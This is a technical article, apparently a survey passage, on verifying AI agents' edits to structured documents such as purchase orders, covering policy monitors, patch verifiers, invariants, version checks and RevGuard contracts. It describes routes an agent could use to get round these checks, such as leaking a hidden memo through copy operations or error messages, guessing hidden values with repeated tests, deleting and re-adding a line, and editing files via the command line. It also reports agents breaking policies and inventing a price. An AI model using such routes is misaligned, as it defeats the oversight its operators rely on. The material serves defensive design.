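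Working enforcement should score 100% when the test uses the same rules that are enforced, so the share of tasks completed without a violation is more informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this share rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% for the airline. For the much smaller Qwen3-32B, it rose from 25.5% to 53.3% in retail. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because a task that an unguarded agent completes by breaking a rule counts as a failure. The checks also increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

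*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses linear temporal logic, a standard notation with operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). The rule `G(search → F cite)` means a citation must eventually follow every search. The language can also limit how many times the agent calls a tool. The software checks the history so far before each call, but checks "eventually" rules only after the run ends.

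The study tested seven models on twelve kinds of workflow built from simple arithmetic tools, and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. In one setting, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. This raised the average score for five models and slightly lowered it for the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the five, rose from 0.60 to 0.87. A harsher setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models scored lower with it than with no enforcement.

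Without enforcement, the models mostly called the tools the right number of times but in the wrong order. They passed 86% to 98% of the checks on call counts but only 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right despite passing only 15% of the sequence checks. Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules from a single reference run for each task, so many of the rules probably banned orderings that would have worked just as well. For an editing agent, it makes sense to require an order only where a different one would do harm.

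### Checking a plan before the agent starts

A monitor that checks one call at a time can let an agent reach a state where every remaining way to finish the task breaks a rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model write a plan first. The plan is a state machine whose transitions are tool calls, and conditions determine which branch to take. A program verifier then checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules.

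In one of their examples, an airline's policy requires the agent to check that no flight on a reservation has already departed before cancelling it. A plan that looks up the reservation, checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours and then cancels would fail verification because it omits the departure check, and the model would have to repair it before making any call. The verifier can also handle "eventually" rules, which require a later follow-up, by checking that every path through the plan includes that follow-up.

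The model may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each actual call against the history. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. Strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan has no such call at that point. The monitor allows it because reading a reservation breaks no rule. A history-based rule can therefore allow harmless actions that the designer of a state machine didn't anticipate.

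He et al. ran four models on 207 tasks and found no rule violations with Soteria. With every alternative they tested, at least 7% of the tasks in each benchmark had a violation. On average, agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation with Soteria as with the best alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation with Soteria, compared with 46.5% with the best alternative.

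The monitor was essential to this. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, verified plans alone resulted in 12 violations and a 50% success rate. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised the success rate to 60%. Soteria's advantage over other methods also depends on how many attempts the model gets at writing a plan. In five repeat runs with three retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

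The 43 tasks involving files, documents and the command line are the closest to document editing. Their rules included reading a Word document before editing it and reading every file back after writing it. Without enforcement, Gemini 3 Flash completed one run in two calls. It fetched some results and wrote them to a file without first looking at the folder or the template there. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. That is an improvement if the rules matter, but the agent finished fewer tasks overall.

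These results also depend on people translating the policies correctly. Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark, and He and colleagues corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results. At least one mismatch remains in their published list. The airline's policy sets compensation at 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case, so an agent could pay 100 dollars per passenger for a delay and still count as fully compliant.

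## Full-state verifiers: checking the document the edit would produce

Schemas and path lists both miss the forgotten total in edit 5 because neither adds up the lines. A full-state verifier can catch it by computing the whole new document and running ordinary code on the old and new versions. It usually runs the schema, phase and path checks as well, so a single program decides whether to commit.

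### The acceptance rule

The formula from Zhang and colleagues doesn't check the phase or the locations a patch reads from. Bai and Cai's system, PatchOptic, checks both, and adding those checks gives a fuller rule. As before, S is the committed state, Δ is the patch and Ŝ is the candidate state. For the current step, F is the set of phases in which it may run, W is its write scope and P is its source scope.

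```
Ŝ = Apply(S, Δ)

Accept =  Parses(Δ)              the patch is well-formed
        ∧ phase(S) is in F       the step may run in this phase
        ∧ targets(Δ) inside W    the patch changes only permitted locations
        ∧ sources(Δ) inside P    the patch reads only permitted locations
        ∧ Ŝ ≠ ⊥                  the patch applies without an error
        ∧ Schema(Ŝ)              the new document fits the schema
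        ∧ Inv(S, Δ, Ŝ)           every invariant holds

New committed state = Ŝ if Accept, otherwise S
```

If one condition fails, the document stays unchanged, and the verifier discards the correct operations in the patch along with the faulty one. *Albilich* (2026) describes the same rule in a system for mathematical research with language models, where the software either applies the whole patch or only records the refusal.

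If the first document fits the schema and the software saves only documents that fit it, every later document fits too, no matter how many edits follow. The same holds for an invariant such as "the total equals the sum of the lines". But this guarantee fails if anything can change the document without running the verifier. For example, an agent with both a patch tool and a command line can use the command line to edit the file directly.

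The software also has to save the same document it checked. Many systems fill in default values or a "last modified" date when they save. That code should run before the checks, because otherwise the saved document will contain unchecked values.

A verifier that has both documents can also list every difference between them and confirm that each one lies inside the write scope. This test never fails if the path check works, but it is still worth having because path comparison is easy to get wrong and comparing the documents doesn't depend on the path check's code.

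### Why the order of the checks matters

Every condition has to hold, so the order might seem unimportant. Some of it is forced, since the software can't check paths in a patch it hasn't parsed or validate a document it hasn't computed. The rest affects what the agent can learn from a refusal. Consider this patch:

```json
[{ "op": "copy", "from": "/internal/memo", "path": "/lines/0/quantity" }]
```

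Suppose the verifier applies the edit first and checks source scope last. The schema check fails because the quantity is now a string, and many validators quote the offending value in the error message. The sample error in the Kubernetes documentation, for example, prints the values of the object that failed, which is harmless there because the user had just typed them. Here the message would contain the confidential memo, so the software would reveal the memo to the model when explaining why it refused the edit. If the verifier checks source scope before it applies anything, it never fetches the memo, and the message only has to name the forbidden path.

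A `test` operation can leak hidden data in a similar way. Suppose the company stored its highest acceptable price as a number, 45, in a hidden field. An agent could submit patches that test whether the field equals 40, then 41, then 42, until one succeeded. Bai and Cai therefore count the path of a `test` as a location that the patch reads. The verifier refuses every guess, right or wrong, for the same reason.

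The schema check should run before the invariants so that their code can assume every field exists and has the right type. JavaScript, for instance, converts text to a number when it multiplies, so a quantity stored as the string "3" times a price of 40 gives 120, and a rule about the amount would pass despite the wrong type. When it adds, it joins text instead, so "80" plus 120 gives "80120". A missing field may crash the code. The verifier should reject the edit when that happens, since otherwise an agent can get past a rule by making its check crash.

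PatchOptic lists its checks in this order: phase, write scope, source scope, application, schema, invariants. Designers can add a precondition before the scope checks and a postcondition after the invariants. This order also happens to put less demanding checks first, since comparing a few paths takes less work than examining a whole document.

### Invariants for the purchase order

The purchase order needs two conditions on its numbers:

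```
A.  For every line:  amount = quantity × unit_price
B.  total = sum of all the amounts
```

The verifier tests them on the document that edit 5 would produce, in which the quantity and amount of L1 are new and the total is not:

| Condition | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A, line L1 | 2 × 40 = 80, correct | 3 × 40 = 120, correct |
| A, line L2 | 1 × 120 = 120, correct | 1 × 120 = 120, correct |
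| B | 80 + 120 = 200, correct | 120 + 120 = 240, but the total is 200 |

Condition B fails, so the verifier rejects the patch. A check that goes through the operations one by one would miss the error because the patch contains no operation on `/total`. The invariant applies to the total whether or not the patch changes it. The verifier can also return both the total (200) and the sum of the amounts (240), which is all the agent needs to fix the error.

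Peppol, an international network through which businesses exchange electronic orders and invoices, already includes both conditions in its rules for purchase orders. Its version of A also handles discounts, surcharges and prices quoted for a batch of items. Another rule requires each line to have a unique identifier, which `uniqueItems` in JSON Schema can't enforce. Peppol marks these three rules as fatal, but some others, such as the rule that an order should have a validity end date, only produce a warning. A verifier for an agent can also separate fatal errors from warnings and let a person review the doubtful cases.

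Rules about money also have to account for rounding. Peppol limits amounts to two decimal places but exempts unit prices. Three items at 0.333 each come to 0.999, so an exact version of A would refuse the properly rounded amount of 1.00. *IBR-071-OM*, Peppol's invoice version of the rule, allows a difference of 0.01. Condition B needs no such allowance because it adds already rounded amounts, and Peppol tests it as a plain equality. The software should still calculate in whole cents or a decimal type, because in the binary arithmetic that most programming languages use by default, 3 × 0.1 comes to 0.30000000000000004.

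Conditions A and B require the numbers to be consistent, and an agent can make them consistent in more than one way. After the refusal, it should set the total to 240. But it could also leave the total at 200 and cut the unit price and amount of L2 from 120 to 80. Then 3 × 40 + 1 × 80 = 200, and both conditions hold. The agent is allowed to write anywhere in `/lines`, so the path check passes too. The order would then have a false price for a product that nobody had mentioned.

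### Invariants that compare the old document with the new one

An order with L2 at 80 is a perfectly valid order, so no rule about a single document can refuse it without also refusing genuine orders at that price. The fault lies in the change, and a third condition can refuse it:

```
C.  For every line whose id is in both S and Ŝ:
    the unit_price in Ŝ equals the unit_price in S
```

The phase transition check is also a rule of this kind, because it compares the phases before and after the edit.

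Kubernetes has both kinds of rule in production. Developers can define their own types of configuration object, each with a schema, and attach rules written in a small expression language called CEL. According to *KEP-2876*, the Kubernetes design proposal for this feature, it is needed because comparing one field with another takes either an expression or a webhook, a separate service that Kubernetes calls to check each change. For example, the rule `self.minReplicas <= self.replicas`, where `self` is the new value, compares two fields of one object, the minimum and actual number of running copies of a program.

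A rule that also mentions `oldSelf`, the value before the update, is a transition rule. The Kubernetes documentation has an example in which a setting can be low, medium or high. The rule blocks a direct change from low to high or back, although both values are valid. Simpler rules can stop a field from changing (`self == oldSelf`) or stop a counter from going down (`self >= oldSelf`). If the purchase order were a Kubernetes object, condition C would look like this:

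```yaml
lines:
  type: array
  x-kubernetes-list-type: map
  x-kubernetes-list-map-keys: ["id"]
  items:
    type: object
    required: ["id", "unit_price"]
    properties:
      id: { type: string }
      unit_price:
        type: number
        x-kubernetes-validations:
          - rule: "self == oldSelf"
            message: "the price of an existing line cannot change"
```

The second and third lines of settings make Kubernetes match old and new lines by `id`. It doesn't accept a transition rule inside a list unless it can match the items this way. If it matched them by position and somebody removed L1, L2 would become the first line. Kubernetes would then compare L2's price of 120 with L1's old price of 40 and treat the difference as a price increase.

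Transition rules run only if both an old and a new value exist, so they don't run when someone creates an object or when an update adds or removes an optional field. An agent can therefore delete L2 in one edit and add it back at a price of 80 in the next, since neither edit changes the price of an existing line. (Doing both in one patch doesn't work, because the rule compares only the documents before and after the patch, and L2 is in both.) The documentation suggests placing a rule on the containing field to control additions and removals. For the purchase order, a rule on `/lines` could stop the agent from removing lines, or allow new lines only at prices from an approved list.

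When a team adds a new invariant, existing documents may already violate it. If an old order has a wrong total, a strict verifier rejects every edit to it, even a correction to the delivery note, until someone fixes the total. Kubernetes handles many such cases through ratcheting. It allows an existing error if the update leaves the invalid part unchanged, but rejects an update that makes a valid part invalid. This exemption doesn't apply to transition rules. A purchase order verifier could similarly skip condition B when neither the lines nor the total has changed.

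The verifier also has to run the invariants on every proposed edit, which takes time. Kubernetes estimates in advance how long each rule could take on the longest input the schema permits, and rejects rules that could take too long. A rule that searches every string in a list can be rejected until its author limits the number of strings and the length of each.

### How a protected value gets into an edit

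Edits 4 and 6 can produce exactly the same document, with the confidential memo in the note. The software fetches the memo in edit 4, while the model types it in edit 6.

The source-scope check stops edit 4. The verifier collects the `from` location of every `copy` and `move` and the `path` of every `test`, and requires each to lie inside the step's source scope. `/internal/memo` is outside that scope, so the verifier refuses the patch. In Bai and Cai's test, the full verifier refused all nine patches that used hidden locations as sources.

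PatchBoard avoids the problem by normally limiting its agents to `add`, `replace` and `test`, so a `copy` fails as soon as the kernel checks the patch's syntax. If a workflow doesn't need to copy or move values, leaving those operations out is easier than maintaining a source scope for them, but a `test` on a hidden field still needs a rule.

None of this stops edit 6, which contains an ordinary `replace` with some text in it:

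```json
{ "op": "replace", "path": "/note",
  "value": "We would accept a price of up to 45 for L1." }
```

The patch's only path is `/note`, where the agent may write, and its operation reads nothing from the document. An invariant that searches the new note for the memo's exact words would catch this patch, but it would miss a paraphrase such as "they'd go as high as forty-five on the first item".

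A restricted view prevents edit 6 by removing the memo before the model is called. For the draft step, the designer lists `/phase`, `/lines`, `/total`, `/note` and `/approval`, and the software copies everything at or below those locations into the prompt. `/internal` isn't on the list, so the model has no memo to repeat. Listing what to include is safer than listing what to hide, because a confidential field added later stays out by default.

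Restricted views work well with patches because a patch leaves unchanged whatever it doesn't include. If the model had to return the whole order, its version would lack `/internal`, and saving it would delete the memo.

The view must keep the document's own addresses. If a step may see only L2 and the software builds the view by dropping L1, L2 becomes the first line in the prompt. The model will then call it `/lines/0`, which is L1 in the full document. The permission check refuses the patch if the step may write only to L2, but otherwise the edit changes the wrong line. To prevent this, the software can show each value with its full pointer or give the lines permanent names.

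A model with a restricted view also has less information about the effects of its edit. If its view includes L1 but not the total, it can't determine that the total has to change. Bai and Cai give this as a main reason to check the whole document, because the verifier has the parts the model was missing.

Hiding a field doesn't guarantee that its contents stay out of the document. In one of Bai and Cai's medical cases, the model wrote a possible diagnosis that matched the hidden one, presumably because it had reached the same conclusion from the symptoms. Hidden contents can also get in through an earlier step. If an agent that may read the memo summarises it in the note, every later agent that may read the note gets the summary. Bai and Cai's verifier checks where a patch reads and writes, but doesn't track where the contents of a permitted field came from.

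### PatchOptic's three regions

In PatchOptic, the designer declares the view, the write scope and the source scope together for each step. Bai and Cai write the declaration as a triple, (O, W, P). O is the projection, the function that produces the model's view from the full document, and the paths it exposes form the read region R. For the draft step of the purchase order, the regions would be:

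| Region | What it limits | Locations |
|---|---|---|
| Read region (R) | What the model sees | `/phase`, `/lines`, `/total`, `/note`, `/approval` |
| Write region (W) | What the patch may change | `/phase`, `/lines`, `/total`, `/note` |
| Source region (P) | What the patch's operations may read while the software applies them | Same as the read region |

The source region must lie inside the read region, and in the prototype the two are equal, so a patch can never fetch a value that the model wasn't allowed to read. The verifier uses the declared regions regardless of what was in the prompt. If a developer pastes the whole order into the prompt by mistake, the verifier still rejects edit 4, but nothing prevents edit 6 any longer.

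Keeping the three regions in one declaration lets software compare steps before any model runs. Delegation limits a helper's other two regions as well as its write scope, so narrowing the write scope doesn't allow the helper a wider view.

Software can also use the regions to find out whether two steps, A and B, in the same phase could run in either order. PatchOptic requires three conditions:

```
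The write region of A and the write region of B do not overlap.
The read region of A and the write region of B do not overlap.
The read region of B and the write region of A do not overlap.
```

Suppose step A corrects the spelling in the note, so it reads and writes only `/note`. Step B updates quantities, so it reads and writes `/lines` and `/total`. The two steps touch separate regions, so the final document is the same whichever runs first. If step A instead summarises the order in the note, it has to read `/lines`, which B changes. The note will list 2 units if A runs first and 3 if B does. The second condition fails, and the software keeps the steps in their original sequence.

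An invariant can make the order of two steps matter even when their regions are separate. For example, a plan may have an advertising budget and a travel budget of 40 each, and an invariant that caps their sum at 100. One step raises advertising to 60 and another raises travel to 60. Each step reads and writes only its own field. Whichever runs first succeeds, and the verifier refuses the other because the sum would be 120. PatchOptic does not certify a pair of steps if an invariant depends on both a field that one step writes and a field that the other writes.

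If every pair in a phase passes, all orders give the same result, because swapping neighbouring steps can turn any order into any other. For six steps, the software makes 15 comparisons instead of trying 720 orders. The proof assumes that each step runs once, without retries, and always produces the same patch from the same view. Language models often produce different patches from the same view, so although the certificate rules out interference between the steps, it doesn't guarantee that two runs of the workflow will match.

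When the certificate isn't available, PatchOptic can apply two finished patches in both orders to copies of the current document and compare the results. This works for any pair of patches, but the comparison is valid only for that document.

### How PatchBoard differs

PatchBoard has the same basic design as PatchOptic, but the two differ in several choices that a designer would have to make:

| | PatchOptic | PatchBoard |
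|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | A policy author, whom the design trusts | A language model, at the start of each task |
| When an agent may act | The verifier checks the phase | Workflow rules decide which agent the kernel calls after each commit |
| Protection against copying hidden values | Source region | No `copy` or `move` in the normal set of operations |
| What the model sees | Everything in the read region | Permitted fields up to a size limit, with summaries of large collections |
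| What the invariants examine | The new document | The old document, the patch and the new document |

PatchBoard limits the size of a view, so a field can be missing only because it didn't fit. Zhang and colleagues' kernel gives priority to the current task, fields the schema requires and recent changes. It shortens older collections to summaries with identifiers, which an agent can use in a later call to request the full version of an item. The view also includes the relevant part of the schema and the reasons for recent refusals.

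In PatchBoard, a commit can trigger rules that start further work. For example, adding an unverified claim to the shared document can trigger a call to the agent that verifies claims. This makes a wrong commit more harmful, because other agents may act on it before anyone notices. A refused patch triggers none of these rules.

The biggest difference is that a model writes the rules. This model, which Zhang and colleagues call the Architect, reads the user's request and writes the schema, the agents' roles, their read and write permissions and the workflow rules. The kernel checks this blueprint against a fixed schema for blueprints. It confirms that every agent named in it exists, that the permitted paths point to real locations, that the size limits are finite and that the workflow rules have the right form. It doesn't check whether the permissions are sensible. If a blueprint let the drafting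 agent write to `/approval/status`, it would pass, and the kernel would then accept edit 2.

Generating the rules saves work when every task has a different structure. A document such as a purchase order keeps the same structure for years, and mistakes in it cost money, so a person can write the permissions once and review them. A model could still propose a first draft of them.

### What the verifier takes on trust

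People get rules wrong too. The Kubernetes documentation gives this rule for an "append-only set", a collection to which users can add items but from which they can't remove any:

```
self.all(element, element in oldSelf)
```

The rule requires every element of the new set to have been in the old one. That allows removals and blocks additions, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. The correct version is `oldSelf.all(element, element in self)`. Another example in the same list is meant to ensure that a value of X can change only to A or B. As written, it also fails if the value stays at X, so it could block edits to unrelated fields. Each rule is a single line of valid code, and a verifier would enforce it on every edit. Two test edits would have exposed these mistakes, one that adds an element to the set and one that leaves the value at X.

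A verifier also can't test facts that aren't in the documents it receives. Kubernetes rules can read only the object that the user is changing. The purchase order's verifier can check that a line's amount matches its price, but not that the supplier charges that price. It could query the supplier's price list, but then the same patch might pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon, and a network fault could block every edit. A compromise is to copy the price list into the document before the check and record which copy the verifier used.

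In *Albilich*, a patch fails validation if it lacks the required supporting evidence. A similar rule for the purchase order could require any approval to cite the manager's message. The verifier could then confirm that the message exists and came from the manager's account. Path and schema checks can't determine whether the message approves this order, because that depends on what its words mean.

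The verifier still misses values that are wrong but satisfy every rule. Edit 7 changes L2 when the user asked for L1. The patch stays inside its permitted locations, the sums are right and no price has changed. The verifier accepts the edit because it doesn't receive the user's instruction as input.

Edit 8 also passes. The committed state already contains the colleague's sentence about the rear entrance, and no rule forbids replacing a note. A rule that notes can only get longer would stop the edit, but it would also stop people from correcting notes. The verifier would need evidence that the agent wrote its patch when the note was still empty. Each patch could provide this by recording the version it was based on, as patches in *Albilich* do.

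## Edits made against an outdated version

Edit 8 erases a colleague's delivery instruction without breaking any rule in the schema, the path list or the invariants. It happens like this:

| Time | Event | Note in the committed state |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The software sends the order to the model | (empty) |
| 10:01 | A colleague saves a delivery instruction | Deliver to the rear entrance |
| 10:02 | The software commits the agent's patch | Quantity of L1 raised to 3 |

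Programmers call this problem a lost update. The IETF's standard for conditional web requests describes it as one client accidentally overwriting another's work. The problem is much older than language models. The web's main standards body published a note on detecting it when several people edit a document online (W3C, 1999).

Agents are more likely to edit an outdated version because they are slow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model may reason for seconds or minutes, while a tool call takes milliseconds, so other people and agents have far longer to change the document between the agent's read and its write. An agent that read the order at 10:00 and returned the whole order instead of a patch would erase everything anyone had saved since then.

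Invariants catch an outdated edit only if it makes the numbers inconsistent. If the colleague had raised L1's price from 40 to 45, the agent's amount of 120 would no longer equal 3 × 45, and the verifier would reject the patch. No such invariant applies to the text of a note, so the verifier can't detect an outdated edit there.

### Checking the version at commit

The simplest remedy is to number the committed states. The software records which version it sent to the model, and compares that number with the current one before it saves:

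```
if base_version == current_version:
    run the other checks, save, and add 1 to current_version
else:
    refuse the patch
```

If the model read version 7 and a colleague's save then produced version 8, the software compares the two version numbers and refuses the model's edit. The comparison and the save have to form one indivisible step, or the colleague could still save between them. None of the six standard checks in Bai and Cai's verifier compares versions, so a designer who copied their list would have to add this one.

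Over HTTP, the server tags each version of a document, and the client returns the tag in the `If-Match` header. If the document has since changed, the server refuses the request with status 412. Bryan and Nottingham's sample patch request includes this header, although the patch format itself has no version field. An Internet-Draft by Jurkovikj proposes requiring the header whenever an agent changes a document.

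http.dev's *if match* says that after a refusal, the client should fetch the current document, redo the change against it and submit the result with the new tag. Retry code that only swaps in the new tag and resends the old patch would pass the version check but still erase the colleague's sentence.

A single version number for the whole document causes needless refusals. If a colleague corrects the note, an agent that is changing only the lines has its edit refused. STORM, the system in Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), gives each file its own version number instead. It records the version of every file an agent reads and refuses a write if any of those files has changed since, including files the agent isn't writing to.

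An edit can go wrong without overwriting anything, so it matters to check what the agent read. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case on a Kubernetes cluster. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty program, while another was setting up a trial copy of one of those services. Before the repair, the second agent looked up which program to use, so it built the copy from the faulty one. The agents never wrote to the same object, and both reported success.

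When STORM refuses a write, it returns the current file, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of the other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work. On 16 programming projects, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests with STORM, and 63.8% when each agent worked in a separate copy and the copies were merged at the end. STORM also beat separate copies with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but with those models a single agent did slightly better than either approach.

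Version checks waste a lot of work when agents work for a long time before they commit. Lyu and colleagues ran ten workloads in which agents were bound to conflict. Checking versions only at the end of each task caused 0.95 restarts per trial, used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another, and took slightly longer. Locking the data in advance gained only 4% in speed, because agents often had to wait for each other's locks. In an editing and reviewing task in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), both methods discarded the reviewer's work in every session.

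Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, instead notifies an agent of the change and lets it decide which steps to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one at a time and used 15% more tokens. But it relies on the model's judgement, and in 5% of trials a notified agent misjudged whether a change mattered. For a purchase order, simply refusing the outdated patch is good enough, because redoing it takes one model call and the refusal doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

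### Testing values inside the patch

A JSON Patch can carry its own check for outdated values. This version of edit 8 starts with two `test` operations:

```json
[
  { "op": "test", "path": "/note", "value": "" },
  { "op": "test", "path": "/lines/0/id", "value": "L1" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/lines/0/quantity", "value": 3 },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/lines/0/amount", "value": 120 },
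  { "op": "replace", "path": "/total", "value": 240 },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/note", "value": "Quantity of L1 raised to 3" }
]
```

The note is no longer empty, so the test on `/note` fails, and the whole patch fails with it. The test on the line's `id` guards against someone inserting a line above L1, which would make `/lines/0` refer to another product. Changes elsewhere in the order don't block the patch.

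The tests have to come first, because a test placed after the last `replace` would compare the agent's own text instead of the colleague's.

Zhang and colleagues let their agents include such tests to guard against outdated views. But a model can omit the tests, and Zhang and colleagues didn't inject any outdated edits, so their results don't show how well this works. It is safer to have the software add a test for every value the patch overwrites, using the values it originally sent to the model. The software can't easily determine which other values the edit depends on. It could test every value it sent, but that amounts to a version check on the whole view and brings back the needless refusals.

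### Merging the two changes

A three-way merge tries to keep two people's edits to the same text. The software compares each edited version with the original, keeps changes that only one person made, and reports a conflict where both changed the same text differently. The version control system Git can apply a patch this way if it still has the original file.

In edit 8, both sides changed the note, so a merge would report a conflict instead of overwriting the colleague's sentence. If the agent had left the note alone, a merge could in principle keep both the new quantity and the delivery instruction. However, Git compares lines of text and usually reports a conflict when two people change neighbouring lines, such as `total` and `note` in the purchase order. A merge that compares JSON fields would avoid that conflict.

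Conflicts are common when coding agents work in parallel. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging agents' proposed changes on GitHub and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of them. Git detects only textual conflicts, so a merge it reports as clean can still be wrong. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) separates textual conflicts from merged code that doesn't compile and from code that compiles but rests on contradictory assumptions.

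*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a case in which one agent makes a program cache prices to speed up lookups, while another adds a function that updates many prices at once, but only in the database. The two changes merge cleanly, but the program then returns the cached price of 100 for an item that now costs 80.

Xia and colleagues also changed functions that an agent's new code depended on, without telling the agent. In 105 of 108 runs, the two changes merged cleanly, but the merged code failed tests that each change had passed alone. A short message describing the other change fixed 89 of 108 runs. The problem appeared in 1 of 834 runs that used pairs of real changes developers had already reviewed. Neither failure rate shows how often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers built the first set to fail and reviewers had probably fixed the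 conflicts in the second.

After merging edits to a structured document, the software should rerun every check on the result before accepting it. The advertising and travel budget edits described earlier, for example, could merge without a conflict and still exceed their joint limit.

### Saving only the previewed state

Many systems compute a preview, check it or show it to a person, and then apply the patch again when they save. If the document or the patch changes in between, the system saves a result that nobody checked. To prevent this, the system can hash the committed state, the proposed edit and the current rules together at preview, hash them again before saving, and refuse to save if the two hashes differ.

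This alone does not stop edit 8. If the colleague saves before the preview, the software applies the old patch to the new order. The preview and the saved document then match, but both lack the delivery instruction. Stopping the edit also requires a record of which version the model read.

### RevGuard's contracts

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REVGUARD*, combine a version check and a binding preview with limits written for each instruction. Their system edits LaTeX projects, and they call the set of limits a contract. In one of their tasks, the agent has to change a paper's title and nothing else:

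| Part of the contract | What it sets | For the change of title |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | The version the contract applies to | The version the agent read |
| Read and write sets | Which files the edit reads and changes | Writes only to `main.tex` |
| Allowed files | Which files the saved edit may touch | `main.tex` |
| Limit on changed lines | How large the edit may be | 2 lines |
| Fragments that must survive | Exact text the edit may not alter | The author's name and two section labels |

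Path permissions usually stay the same across instructions, while this contract covers a single edit. The editing model can't loosen the contract after proposing a change.

Users won't write such a contract for every request, so one model drafts it from the instruction and part of the project. Ordinary code checks the draft's format and confirms that the files and fragments exist. A second model, with its own prompt, reviews the draft and returns a revised version. Code builds the final contract from both versions. It drops redundant clauses, calculates the line limit where it can, and keeps the draft's protections on editable files unless they cover text that the user asked to replace.

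### RevGuard's tests

The main test had 12 tasks from two LaTeX templates. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each task twice with each of three kinds of contract, for a total of 144 episodes. In every task, the test software planted a fault before the commit, such as an unauthorised change to the edit or to the project, and none of these faults reached the saved document.

| Contract | Tasks completed | Planted faults committed |
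|---|---|---|
| Drafted by a model | 46 of 48 | 0 |
| Drafted, then reviewed by a second model | 46 of 48 | 0 |
| Written by the task's author | 44 of 48 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues' own contracts did worst, which the team attributes to terms so strict that they led to safe but useless refusals. The evidence for this is thin, because only one of the four failures was clearly such a refusal. In that run, an agent detected a planted fault and withdrew its whole edit. The other three failures were miswritten citations or runs that reached the step limit.

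Before review, 24 of the 48 contracts allowed the intended edit without unnecessary restrictions, a standard Chen and colleagues call authorization. After review, 31 did. No contract got worse, and none lost a necessary protection.

Task success stayed the same because the unnecessary restrictions rarely blocked the edit. Both failures with unreviewed contracts came from drafts that protected a title the agent was instructed to replace. With reviewed contracts, the agents completed those tasks, but two other runs failed because of editing mistakes or the step limit, which a better contract doesn't fix. With so few tasks, the true effect of review on task success could plausibly range from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 10.

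A larger test compared five methods on 30 new tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third editing model. Chen and colleagues later ran Git on the same tasks at a reviewer's request:

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults committed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Unguarded patch | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch bound to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Drafted contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
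| Drafted and reviewed contract | 151 of 180 | 0 |
| Git three-way merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |

(One whole-file run has no result because the model provider kept returning errors.)

Successes and committed faults account for 178 of the 180 runs with unguarded patches. The low success rate therefore mostly reflects how often a planted fault got through, and is little evidence of how often agents make such mistakes unprompted. With a contract, the preview exposed the fault, so the agent could repair its edit and try again. Replacing the whole file was safe only because it almost never completed a task.

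Git succeeded in all 36 runs that tested concurrent changes. In the other 144, it completed only 17 tasks and committed all 123 faults. Without a contract, it could not detect that a change was too large or in the wrong file. Of the 180 runs, 176 reached the merge, and all 176 merged cleanly, so the test did not show what happens when two people change the same text, as in edit 8.

Before the larger test, Chen and colleagues had registered a series of gates, conditions that the results had to meet in order. One gate required complete contract protection in all 180 reviewed runs, but only 179 had it. In the remaining run, the reviewing model twice specified a fragment to preserve that did not exist in the file, because its escape characters were wrong. RevGuard did not install the contract or start the edit. This outcome was safe but failed the gate, so by their own rules the test was inconclusive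 and its later comparisons are only descriptive. In one of these comparisons, reviewed contracts had a lower success rate, with 151 successes against 161, although review had again made some contracts less restrictive and none more restrictive.

They then changed the reviewer's prompt and the code that builds the contract, and ran 96 more episodes. All the contracts were valid, but the escaping error never recurred, so the only direct test of the repair was a replay of the original faulty response.

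All of these tests used small, localized LaTeX edits with exact right answers, and a count of zero covers only the faults that the researchers planted. In one of the 96 episodes, the agent made an error that no contract caught. It was supposed to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?" but instead changed a comment near the top of the file that contained the same words. RevGuard saved the edit because it was based on the current version, touched the right file and stayed within two lines.

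## Permitted edits that are wrong: checking meaning

The agent that changed a comment instead of a heading satisfied every term of its RevGuard contract, but its edit was wrong because the user had asked for something else. Schemas, path lists, invariants and version checks all accept an edit like this because it breaks no written rule. To catch it, software needs either the user's instruction or evidence from outside the document.

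### Four kinds of permitted error

**Invented values.** Suppose the user asks for five units of a new product, L3, and doesn't give a price. The agent submits this patch:

```json
[
  { "op": "add", "path": "/lines/-",
    "value": { "id": "L3", "quantity": 5, "unit_price": 12, "amount": 60 } },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/total", "value": 260 }
]
```

The sums are right, and the rule against changing prices covers only existing lines. But the agent made up the price of 12.

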